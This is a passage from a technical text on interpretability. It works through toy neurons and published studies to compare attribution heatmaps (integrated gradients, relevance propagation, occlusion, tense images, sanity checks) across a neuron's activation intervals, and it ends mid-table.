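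The claim that the "Despair" feature needs the pills and the face together is stronger than either paper's tests support. Testing it would take four versions of the same photograph: the original, one with the pills painted out, one with the face painted out, and one with both painted out. If the feature needs both, it should fire only on the original. If it still fires with the face painted out, the pills are enough. An attribution map could highlight both the pills and the face in either case.

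## Heatmaps for weak, middling and zero activations

An attribution map accounts for the size of a neuron's activation by dividing up the difference between the neuron's value on an image and on a baseline, such as a black image. For an image from a middling interval, a researcher also wants to know why the activation isn't lower and why it isn't higher, and different regions can be responsible for each.

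The toy neuron a = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) has an activation of 1 on input A (x1 = 1, x2 = 1), 0.2 on B (0.8 and 0.4) and 0 on C (0.5 and 0.3). With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients for B give x1 a score of 0.133 and x2 a score of 0.067. With A as the baseline, the scores are −0.2 and −0.6, which add up to the difference of −0.8 between the activations on B and A. With C as the baseline, they are 0.15 and 0.05, so B has a higher activation than C mostly because of x1. The zero-baseline map makes x2 look less important than x1, although x2's low value is the main reason B falls below A's interval.

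Subtracting the interval's lower bound from the activation doesn't solve this, because subtracting a constant changes neither the gradient nor how much the activation drops when part of the image is covered. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) note in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that in relevance propagation the constant only alters a bias, so the map stays essentially the same. Using a different reference input does change the map, as does using a target that stays at zero up to the bound, such as max(0, f(x) − bound).

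They illustrate this with an auction where the higher of two bids, 1,100 and 900, sets the price. Both bidders share the credit for the price being above zero, with Shapley values of 650 and 450. If the reference price is 1,000 instead, the first bidder gets credit for the whole excess of 100 and the second gets none. A neuron that takes the maximum of two parts behaves the same way.

### Three causes of a middling activation

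A middling activation can come from weak evidence, from strong evidence that something else partly cancels, or from an image that has only one of the two parts needed for a high activation. The neuron d = max(0, x1 + x2 − x3) from the previous section can produce all three cases. Its activation is 2 on a strong image with x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, and 1 on each image in the table.

| Cause | x1, x2, x3 | LRP, z+ rule | Integrated gradients from zero | Integrated gradients from the strong image |
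|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5, 0 |
| Strong evidence, partly cancelled | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, −1 |
| One of two parts | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, −1, 0 |

The z+ rule leaves out inhibition, so weak evidence and cancelled evidence get identical maps. Integrated gradients keep the sign, so the cancellation appears as a −1 on x3. But even a signed map with a zero baseline can't show that a part is missing. On the image with one part, it highlights only x1, as it would for a neuron that doesn't depend on x2. With the strong image as the baseline, the missing part gets a score of −1.

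This comparison is harder with photographs, because integrated gradients compare two images pixel by pixel. One photograph may have a wheel where the other has sky, and the intermediate images on the path between them are blends of the two. An edited copy of the same photograph, for example with a window painted in, is a cleaner reference, provided that its activation falls in the neighbouring interval. The researcher can also sum each channel's contributions in an earlier layer over all positions and compare the totals, so that the position of a wheel doesn't affect the comparison.

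### Choosing what to compare with

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) recommend choosing references to fit the question. To explain why a program graded an essay B+, they would compare it with essays graded A−, the next grade up, rather than with all essays. For a neuron, the equivalent references are images sampled from the neighbouring interval. Each reference r gives scores that add up to f(x) − f(r), and the researcher can average or group these scores across references.

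They tried this on a model that scores loan applications. When they compared one rejected application with all applications, the applicant's credit score and income each received an attribution of 0.00. Both rose to 0.02 when they compared the application with accepted ones only. The effect is small, and the data were tables rather than images, but the example shows how irrelevant references can hide a contribution.

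Neighbouring references can hide important features too. Merrick and Taly also studied a function that returns 1 only when two features are both present. The function treats the features alike, but their Shapley values were 0.05 and 0.45 because the first was present in 90% of the references and the second in 50%. Likewise, if nearly every image in the neighbouring interval contains a wheel, the wheel will get little credit, even if the neuron can't fire without it.

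Shapley methods often use the average output as the reference when none is chosen. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may be no input with that output. For example, if a neuron's activation is always either 0 or close to 9, no image has an activation near the average.

Letzgus and colleagues compared reference ages on a network that predicts a person's age from a photograph. For a 96-year-old, the map relative to an age of 10 highlighted all the facial features, while the map relative to 80 mostly highlighted the area around the eyes. For a 50-year-old, the map relative to 40 had no strongly positive or negative regions on the face. They made these maps with a modified form of relevance propagation that rewrites the network's last layers around the reference age. On five small non-image datasets, this method's scores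 were closer to Shapley values than those from an ordinary map multiplied by a constant, with an average error more than 22% lower. The experiments concern model outputs, and the face maps show only three people.

In research on classifiers, "contrastive" refers to a slightly different comparison. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pointwise questions, such as "Why husky?", from contrastive ones, such as "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". For the contrastive question, it explains the difference between two class scores, f_A − f_B. It also drops Grad-CAM's last step, which removes negative values, because evidence against class A matters here.

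They evaluate such maps with a deletion test that tracks the gap between the two classes' probabilities. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Iterated Integrated Attributions, which some of the same researchers had developed, scored 25.1, Grad-CAM 22.6 and ordinary integrated gradients 13.5, where higher is better. Every map in the comparison was contrastive, so the scores don't show how much worse a pointwise map would do on a contrastive question.

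An interval contrast compares one neuron's activation on two images. A class contrast, f_A − f_B, compares two outputs on the same image, so it could explain why one fur neuron responds more than another but can't explain why a neuron's activation is 3 instead of 6. *CASE* (2025) takes a related approach for classes by removing the component of the target's gradient that it shares with the average gradient of the most easily confused classes.

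*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) is closer to an interval contrast, because it compares an image with a reference image. It explains the distance between the network's embeddings of the two images, marking regions that bring them closer in red and regions that push them apart in blue. When the method compared a car with a bicycle, it marked most of the car as different, but not the wheels. The method hasn't been shown to work for a single neuron's activation, which can be equal on two images that otherwise have little in common.

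### Maps of inputs B and C

The toy neuron's three inputs show what happens to ordinary maps as the activation falls.

| Method | A (activation 1) | B (activation 0.2) | C (activation 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.133, 0.067, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Cover one part | 1, 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients on the pre-activation | 1, 1, 0 | 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0 |

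The gradient is the same for A and B, because a small change to either part has the same effect in both. Integrated gradients reflect the smaller activation and the unequal parts. The neuron is active only over the last sixth of the path from zero to B, so each part gets a sixth of its strength.

Occlusion no longer ranks the parts. Covering x1 lowers B's pre-activation from 0.2 to −0.6, and covering x2 lowers it to −0.2, but the activation stops at zero, so it drops by 0.2 in both cases. No drop can exceed the activation itself, and for a weak image, covering any one of many different regions may be enough to remove all of it. Those regions then get equal scores, even if they affect the pre-activation differently. Smaller or partly transparent covers can restore the ranking. Halving x1 still brings B's activation to zero, but reducing x1 by a quarter of its strength lowers the activation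 by 0.2, while doing the same to x2 lowers it by 0.1.

At C, the gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion are all zero, but the deconvnet gives the same map as at A because it ignores whether a unit is on. C has no inhibitor to cover, but when something does inhibit the neuron, occlusion can produce nonzero scores even at zero activation. For example, on an image with x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0.3 and x3 = 1, neuron d is at zero, and covering x3 raises its activation to 0.8.

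For images like C, the researcher can explain the pre-activation instead. It is −1 on the zero baseline and −0.2 on C, and integrated gradients give (0.5, 0.3, 0), which sums to the rise of 0.8. The map attributes more of this rise to x1 than to x2, which the blank maps of the activation can't show. The researcher should note in the caption that the neuron is off, because later layers receive the same zero for C as for a blank image.

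If the activation value is the maximum over positions, every position is zero on a zero-activation image, so the backward pass should start where the pre-activation is highest. If the activation value is the mean, the researcher has to decide whether to average pre-activations over all positions, including strongly negative ones that ReLU would normally set to zero.

A TopK SAE needs a different target, because a feature with a positive pre-activation can still have zero activation. The target is the feature's pre-activation minus the smallest pre-activation in the top k. The class contrast f_A − f_B carries over directly here, because the feature competes with others on the same image.

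### Excitation and inhibition in the same image

A zero activation can also result from strong excitation cancelled by equally strong inhibition. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) studies such images to find out what a neuron's negative weights do. ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so pushing the pre-activation far below zero has no more effect than bringing it to zero. In the paper's example, negative weights are useful because they stop a banana detector from firing at a duck's bill.

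They find tense images in four steps:

1. Multiply each activation hᵢ in an earlier layer by the gradient of the neuron's pre-activation with respect to it, which gives a score sᵢ.
2. Add up the positive scores to get the excitation E⁺, and the sizes of the negative scores to get the inhibition E⁻.
3. Keep the images whose pre-activation is below zero by less than half a standard deviation. (The paper prints this lower bound without its minus sign.)
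4. Rank these images by E⁺ + E⁻ and take the top ten.

For neuron d, the inputs (0.5, 0.4, 1) and (0, 0, 0.1) both have a pre-activation of −0.1. The first has a total of 1.9 and the second 0.1, so the ranking separates a cancelled response from an almost empty image.

The method assumes that E⁺ − E⁻ is close to the pre-activation, an assumption that fails when biases are large. At C, the toy neuron a has an excitation of 0.8 and no inhibition, so only the bias makes its pre-activation negative. Hamblin and colleagues checked the assumption on 20 class scores. The sums followed the scores almost perfectly when computed from most hidden layers, but much less well when computed from pixels or in networks with batch normalisation, a rescaling step that ResNets also use.

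The main case is a curve detector in InceptionV1, unit 379 of layer mixed3b. Its top-activating images contain curves in the preferred orientation, and its most inhibiting images contain curves in the opposite orientation. Some tense images have an exciting curve in one place and an inhibiting curve in another, which a signed map shows in red and blue. The top-activating images don't show that an inhibiting curve can suppress the response to an exciting one.

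In other tense images, excitation and inhibition come from different channels at the same position, so the heatmap marks one region for both and can't show which property excites the neuron and which inhibits it. Hamblin and colleagues separate the two by synthesising images that exaggerate either the positive or the negative scores. On 20 random units in each of five layers, these images raised or lowered activation as intended.

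Images with the lowest pre-activations are a poor substitute for tense images in later layers. In an experiment, 48 people saw images that strongly excited a direction in a layer and had to pick the image that inhibited it most. They did significantly better in the first layer than in a middle and a late layer. In the first layer, inhibiting images look roughly like the exciting ones with reversed colours.

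Inhibition also affects middling intervals. Hamblin and colleagues grouped images by their scores for another unit, mixed3b:9, and found that broad, smooth patterns inhibit it. When these patterns appear with exciting ones, the activation is only moderate. A researcher who looked only at the activation might mistake such an image for one with weak evidence.

Tense images are harder to interpret in deep layers. When features are in superposition, an unrelated object can excite and inhibit a neuron at once, as happened in small artificial networks that Hamblin and colleagues trained. In InceptionV1, neurons shared almost none of their top-activating images, but in deeper layers the same images had the largest E⁺ + E⁻ for many neurons. These images often showed one prominent thing, such as a dog's face or an emergency vehicle. Before concluding that a dog inhibits a particular neuron, a researcher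 should check whether the same photograph is tense for most neighbouring neurons.

### Colour scales

A heatmap program divides the scores by some maximum to turn them into colours. The table shows the colour intensities for the toy neuron's integrated gradients under three rules.

| Divide by | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The map's own highest score | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| A's highest score (0.5) for both | 1, 1, 0 | 0.27, 0.13, 0 |
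| The image's activation | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |

When each map has its own scale, B's strongest part is as bright as A's, although A's activation is five times larger. Separate scales work for finding the most important region within a single image, but not for comparing rows from different intervals. They can also turn rounding errors in a near-zero map into bright spots.

A shared scale is right for comparing the strength of evidence across intervals, as long as the method's scores have the same unit as the activation. Integrated gradients meet this condition, so a score of 0.133 means 0.133 of activation. The values of an optimised mask run from 0 to 1 on every image, so a shared scale doesn't make them comparable. Hamblin and colleagues scale their maps across images, so patches of plain colour that neither excite nor inhibit the curve detector correctly come out blank.

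Dividing a heatmap by the neuron's activation shows how the credit is split, regardless of the total. This helps check whether weakly and strongly activating images depend on the same parts in the same proportions, but it can't be used at zero activation.

On a shared scale, weak rows can be too faint to read. In the earlier worked example, the highest activation was about 9.1, so a score of 0.5 would appear at about 5% intensity if a single pixel received all the credit for the strongest image. A separate scale for each interval makes the weaker rows visible, but the figure needs a numbered colour bar beside every row. Brightness also depends on how widely a method spreads the credit. Dividing the same activation evenly over 1,000 pixels instead of 10 makes each score a hundred times smaller, so it helps to print the sum of the scores too.

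### Comparing maps across intervals

Averaging the maps within an interval can remove the differences the researcher wants to find. Averaged over the three images of neuron d with an activation of 1, the scores are 0.83, 0.5 and −0.33, which don't describe any of the three images. Merrick and Taly found a similar problem in a model of bicycle rentals. For a prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day had an average score of only about 3 because positive and negative scores cancelled, yet it had the largest absolute score against more than 60% of the references.

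They recommend clustering the scores before averaging. In a model of people's incomes, capital gains had an average score of −0.03 across all references, but −0.70 in a cluster that held 4.4% of them. For a neuron, the researcher can cluster either the maps of different images or one image's maps against different references. The procedure then looks like this:

1. **Target.** Explain the same number in every row, reduced over positions in the same way. Use the activation if all the intervals are above zero, and the pre-activation if the comparison includes inactive images.
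2. **Baseline.** Draw one set of maps from a fixed baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists zeros, the average input and a blurred image as common choices. Draw a second set against references from the interval above, and a third against the interval below, and record the activation of every reference.
3. **Sign.** Keep negative scores, and use one colour for zero in every map. For images near zero, record E⁺ and E⁻ as well, so that empty and tense images don't end up in the same group.
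4. **Scale.** Use a shared scale to compare strength, and add maps on their own scale if the weak rows are too faint. Print the activation and the sum of the scores beside each image.
5. **Grouping.** Align the maps on the position where the neuron responds most strongly, or replace them with each earlier channel's total contribution. Cluster these within each interval, then average within each cluster and report its size and spread. Show a few individual maps from every cluster, since an average can still combine images that reached the same activation for different reasons.

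## Known failures of saliency maps

Comparing heatmaps across activation intervals makes sense only if each heatmap depends on the neuron it is supposed to explain, and some barely do. Others change when a researcher alters a detail that doesn't affect the neuron, or edits the image too slightly for people to notice. Researchers have also proved that certain methods can't answer certain questions. Nearly all the experiments used class scores, but much of the reasoning also applies to hidden neurons.

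### Maps that survive random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 with random ones in 17 steps, block by block from output to input, and compared the new heatmap with the original after each step. They also trained small networks to classify digits and clothes with shuffled labels, until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training images. They then compared their heatmaps with those from networks trained on the real labels. If a method's heatmaps stay the same in such tests, they can't reveal anything that the network learned.

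| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Signs change, outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit stays highlighted |

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, whether the maps appear to change depends on how they are compared. The rank correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but with absolute values the maps stayed similar and the bird in the photograph was still visible. Its outline remains because both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value (or its difference from the baseline). In an image of a white digit on black, every black pixel therefore scores zero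 whatever the gradient is.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. Its output looked much like some of the heatmaps. To explain the resemblance, they analysed a network that applies a single 3×3 filter followed by a ReLU and sums the results over all positions. For a pixel inside a plain area, the nine surrounding ReLUs are all on or all off, so the gradient is the same throughout the area. Near an edge, some are on and some are off, so the gradient differs there and the map shows edges even if the filter is random.

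This one-filter network is also the closest the paper comes to examining a hidden neuron, since its output is a first-layer neuron's mean activation times the number of positions. The main experiments used only class scores. However, Adebayo and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2016 finding that some backpropagation methods lack "neuron discriminativity", meaning the map hardly depends on which neuron it starts from.

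### Why some methods redraw the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) traced the problem to the rule that blocks negative signals during the backward pass. It analysed a random three-layer convolutional network, then more realistic ones, and concluded that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet partly reconstruct the input image.

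For example, suppose a patch has two pixels with the values 3 and 1, and the first layer has eight filters: (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and their negatives. Only the first four fire on the patch. If the backward signal reaching each of them is 1, the map is the sum of the four filters, (3, 1), which is exactly the patch. If the signals are 1, −1, −1 and 1, the ordinary gradient is (1, −3), which doesn't resemble the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the two negative signals and gives (2, −1), where the first pixel is brighter, as in the patch.

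A filter fires only on patches that match it to some degree, so adding up the firing filters with positive weights tends to rebuild the patch. The class or neuron where the backward pass starts affects only the weights in that sum, so the same reasoning should apply to maps of hidden neurons, at least when several layers lie below them.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) gives a different explanation, which also fits the z+ rule of relevance propagation. That rule passes down only positive shares, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, a long chain of such matrices approaches rank 1, so every starting point leads to the same map, up to a constant factor.

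For example, suppose each layer has two units, and each unit sends two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one third to the other. If all the relevance starts in the left unit, the split between left and right is 0.667 to 0.333 after one layer and 0.502 to 0.498 after five. If it starts in the right unit, the split after five layers is 0.498 to 0.502. The map still varies from image to image because the shares do, but after five layers it hardly depends on which unit the researcher picked. If this describes real networks, two neurons in an early layer should get clearly different z+ maps, and two in a late layer should get nearly identical ones.

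The theory isn't settled. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a third explanation, based on how closely the backward signal aligns with the input. It reports three experiments in which this explanation predicts the maps' behaviour better than the earlier two.

### Whether the randomisation test misleads

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images makes failure likely. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, and many ImageNet photographs show one centred object. A correct map for a trained network and a map for a random one may both highlight that object because the image contains little else.

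They therefore built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to name the picture from one group of classes, such as an espresso, and ignore the picture from another group, such as a baboon. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso on the fine-tuned network, but highlighted both pictures on a random network and on the same network before fine-tuning. Plain gradients behaved the same way, so both methods passed.

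These example maps from Yona and Greenfeld have no scores and concern class outputs. They do show that guided backpropagation can respond to training, which is compatible with the reconstruction account if training determines which patches reach the later layers. But the experiments compare different networks. They don't test whether the method can distinguish neurons within the same network, which a researcher comparing neuron heatmaps needs it to do.

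*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) examines two tests that give contradictory results. Guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation do worse than gradient methods in the randomisation test. But they did clearly better than gradient methods when Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and measured the fall in the class score. Binder and colleagues attribute the contradiction to problems with the randomisation test, for three reasons.

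One weakness of the randomisation test is that noise gets the best score. The test counts a method as sensitive if its maps change greatly when the network's weights are randomised, and two unrelated patterns of random dots are about as different as maps can be. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps gradient maps pass.

Randomising a network's top layers leaves the activations below them unchanged, so regions with large activations will probably still dominate the saliency map. By the formula in Binder and colleagues' paper, if the activations in one group are at least five times those in another group of equal size, the chance that random weights let the smaller ones contribute more is at most about 6%. They kept the layers of a VGG-16 up to the twelfth and randomised the rest with five different seeds. Faces and the outline of a fish stayed relevant in the maps, and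 the lake and the grass stayed irrelevant. A map of the summed activations of layer 12 showed a similar pattern, but its target was the whole hidden layer, not a single neuron.

The remaining reason is that some networks hardly change when one layer is randomised. In a ResNet, a skip connection carries each block's input past the block's weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed clearly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

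They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but that researchers shouldn't use it to rank methods. That seems right, though their own evidence for guided backpropagation is also questionable. In the earlier comparison by Kim and colleagues, which set random pixels to zero instead of blurring whole regions, guided backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient.

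*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses this test. It randomises the layers of a new transformer and takes the low similarity between the original and resulting maps as a sign that the original maps show what the model sees. If Binder and colleagues are right, low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights in some way.

For a hidden neuron, the randomisation has to start with the neuron's own incoming weights and work downwards, because randomising the layers above it affects neither its activation nor its map. It also helps to draw maps for several other neurons in the same layer on the same image, without randomising any weights. If these maps all look like the original neuron's map, that map is not specific to the neuron, whatever the result of the randomisation test.

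### Input coding and the choice of baseline

A program can store brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0. If the first layer's biases compensate for the difference, the network gives each image the same output on either scale. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* that such a constant shift still changes the maps of many methods. They propose input invariance, the requirement that a map respond to a change in the input the same way the network does.

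The toy neuron a = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) shows the effect. If we subtract 1 from every input, so that y = x − 1, the same neuron becomes max(0, y1 + y2 + 1). The table gives the maps for input B, where x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.4. The activation is 0.2 in both codings.

| Method | Coded 0 to 1 | Coded −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.8, 0.4, 0 | −0.2, −0.6, 0 |
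| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.133, 0.067, 0 | −0.2, −0.6, 0 |
| Integrated gradients from a black image | 0.133, 0.067, 0 | 0.133, 0.067, 0 |

Pixel values can be coded so that zero means black or so that zero means white. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero therefore compares the input image with a black image under one coding and a white image under the other, even though the researcher didn't choose to change the baseline. Specifying the baseline as a picture instead of a number solves this. Gradient times input has no baseline to specify, so its map depends on the coding.

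Kindermans and colleagues discuss model predictions, but the problem applies equally to hidden neurons, because the adjusted biases in the first layer leave every later activation unchanged. (In a convolutional network, the padding around the image has to shift as well, or positions near the border will change.)

Even after fixing the coding, a researcher still has to choose a baseline picture. A black baseline hides the importance of black pixels. Suppose a neuron responds to darkness, with e = max(0, 1 − x1). On a black tyre, x1 is 0 and the activation is 1, but the map from a black baseline is blank because the neuron is equally active on the baseline. With a white baseline, x1 gets the full score of 1. A researcher who used only the black baseline might conclude that the tyre doesn't matter.

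In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) compared a baseline with every feature at zero to one with every feature at its minimum, and tested how well the resulting scores predicted the effect of small changes. The zero baseline was generally worse, but both were often close to guessing. Choosing the better one in advance would have required strong knowledge of the data and the network. Tests of heatmaps have a similar weakness. When Poolpol and colleagues used black patches to remove parts of breast scans, every method in their main comparison scored within 0.01 of a random order.

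### Small edits that redraw the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that two similar images with the same prediction can get very different heatmaps. For 1,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, they compared the direction of pixel change that alters the heatmap fastest with the direction that alters the prediction fastest. The two were roughly perpendicular, so an edit can change the heatmap while hardly affecting the prediction. They add that this doesn't make heatmaps meaningless, just as images that fool a classifier don't make classifiers useless.

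Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, drastically changed heatmaps while keeping the network's output constant, and explained why this is possible. Images with the same output form a surface in the space of images, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to that surface. Where the surface curves sharply, a short step along it can therefore greatly change the gradient's direction.

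The neuron b = max(x1, x2) is an extreme case because its surface has a corner. Its gradient is (1, 0) at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.99, but (0, 1) at x1 = 0.99 and x2 = 1. The activation is 1 at both points, yet changing each part by 0.01 moves all the credit from one part to the other.

ReLUs produce such corners, and Dombrowski and colleagues reduce the curvature by replacing them with a smooth function, softplus:

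s(z) = log(1 + e^(βz)) / β.

A smaller β makes the bend at zero gentler. Since max(x1, x2) equals x2 plus a ReLU of x1 − x2, the replacement also works for b. With β = 10, the gradient is (0.525, 0.475) at the first point and (0.475, 0.525) at the second, so the small change now makes little difference to the gradient. The smoothing also changes the neuron itself, raising its activation from 1 to about 1.06.

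Both works concern class outputs. The geometry applies to any single number a network computes, including a hidden neuron's activation. But an edit that preserves the class score may well change the neuron's activation, so these demonstrations don't show how easily someone could change a hidden neuron's map while keeping its activation fixed. Most researchers who sample images don't face an attacker. For them, the risk is that two nearly identical photographs, such as neighbouring video frames, get different maps that look like evidence of two different causes.

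### Training networks for steadier maps

If curvature is the cause, training a network to be smoother should help. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a bound for a single-layer model f(x) = H(w · x), where H is a smooth activation function:

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖.

Here g is the gradient map, and H″, the second derivative of H, measures how sharply H bends. The map can change quickly only if H bends sharply or the weights are large.

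Bhusal and colleagues then tested adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small changes chosen to raise its error as much as possible. As expected, the saliency maps became more concentrated on a few pixels and changed less when random noise was added to the image. But they changed more relative to the change in the network's outputs. To counter this, the team added a block that blurs the feature maps early in the network. The table shows the results for gradient maps.

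| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Instability relative to output | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Instability relative to output | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
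| ImageNette | Instability relative to output | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Blurring removed most of the added instability on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette but almost none on CIFAR-10, and it never made the maps more stable than those from ordinary training. Accuracy fell by 10 percentage points on two datasets and nearly 30 on the third. In a study with 65 graduate students, 58% found the maps from the blurred networks the most comprehensible, while 15% preferred those from ordinary training. These ratings do not show that the maps were more accurate, but a separate removal test found faithfulness mostly unchanged or better.

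The experiments used class scores of convolutional networks. Retraining is in any case a poor remedy for someone studying a neuron in an existing network, because the retrained network has different weights and the steadier map belongs to a different neuron.

### Questions that some maps can't answer

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output on the image minus the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole output. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

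The theorem is about a person who wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves by up to a distance δ from its present value, and who has only the attribution to go on. It needs two premises:

1. At least part of the baseline lies outside that range. A black image usually satisfies this for a feature that isn't itself nearly black.
2. The functions under consideration are varied enough. They must include ones that follow any behaviour of interest inside the range and continue in straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

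Suppose the person has to decide between two behaviours, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Specificity is the probability of accepting the first when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second when it is true, each taken for the least favourable function. Whatever rule the person uses to read the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

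A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

Two functions of a single feature show the idea behind the proof. The feature is 0.5 in the image and 0 in the baseline. The function f(x) = 0.5 + x rises everywhere. The function g(x) equals 0.5 + 1.5x up to x = 0.4 and 1.5 − x after that, so it falls around the image. Both functions equal 0.5 at the baseline and 1 at the image, and completeness requires the score to equal the difference, 0.5, in both cases. Yet a slight increase in the feature from 0.5 raises f and lowers g. The score reflects the total change between the baseline and the image, most of which happens far from the image.

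Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. One is recourse, deciding whether to raise or lower a feature to increase the output. For a neuron, this would mean predicting whether it fires more strongly when a patch gets brighter. The other is finding spurious features, for example by checking whether the output reacts to a watermark. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient perfectly determines whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while complete and linear methods still have no guarantee.

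Saliency maps can also perform poorly on average. For functions of the form *a*xⁿ − x, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the score differs in sign from the slope at the image between 25% and 50% of the time.

They also tried the two tasks on trained networks, using five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset and 20 examples per network. Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method performed close to chance.

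The image result is very poor, but the test was unusual for heatmaps. Each feature was a single pixel, changed by up to 10% of its range. People reading a heatmap think about regions, and more about what would happen if a wheel were removed than if one pixel were dimmed.

The theorem concerns the worst case in a large class of functions, so a particular trained network may behave better. Its first premise excludes changes large enough to reach the baseline, such as replacing a part with black. Integrated gradients can fail on those changes too, as neuron b showed in an earlier section, but the theorem doesn't explain that failure. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that aren't both complete and linear, such as Grad-CAM and single-patch occlusion, but this doesn't guarantee that they work.

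The proof doesn't depend on the output being a class score, so it also applies to hidden neurons if their functions are varied enough. A neuron deep in a network probably meets this condition, but a first-layer neuron doesn't. It is a weighted sum followed by one ReLU, so its gradient describes it completely while it is on.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and recording what happens. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of input, n runs with randomly chosen changes detect a response larger than ε with a probability of at least

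1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and never report a response that isn't there. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect a response to one feature 92% of the time. For ten features that can all vary independently, the paper puts the cost at roughly 20,000 runs. Fading a whole region with a single control would turn thousands of pixels into one feature, but the answer would then apply only to fading.

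*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues, with a computer-checked proof, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The argument starts from the fact that equally good models can rely on different features, so it matters for claims about neurons in separately trained networks and much less for a map of one neuron in one network.

### Weak activations, close to the kink

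An image from a low interval puts a neuron just above the kink, where its ReLU switches off. No study appears to have measured how the failures above vary across one neuron's activation intervals, so what follows is mostly inferred from the toy neuron. The table adds a weaker image, W, with x1 = 0.65, x2 = 0.4 and an activation of 0.05.

| | A (activation 1) | B (activation 0.2) | W (activation 0.05) |
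|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that switches the neuron off | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Chance that noise of 0.1 per part does so | Almost 0% | 8% | 36% |
| Share of the path from zero on which the neuron is on | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| Total of integrated gradients with five steps | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Total of gradient times input, divided by the activation | 2 | 6 | 21 |

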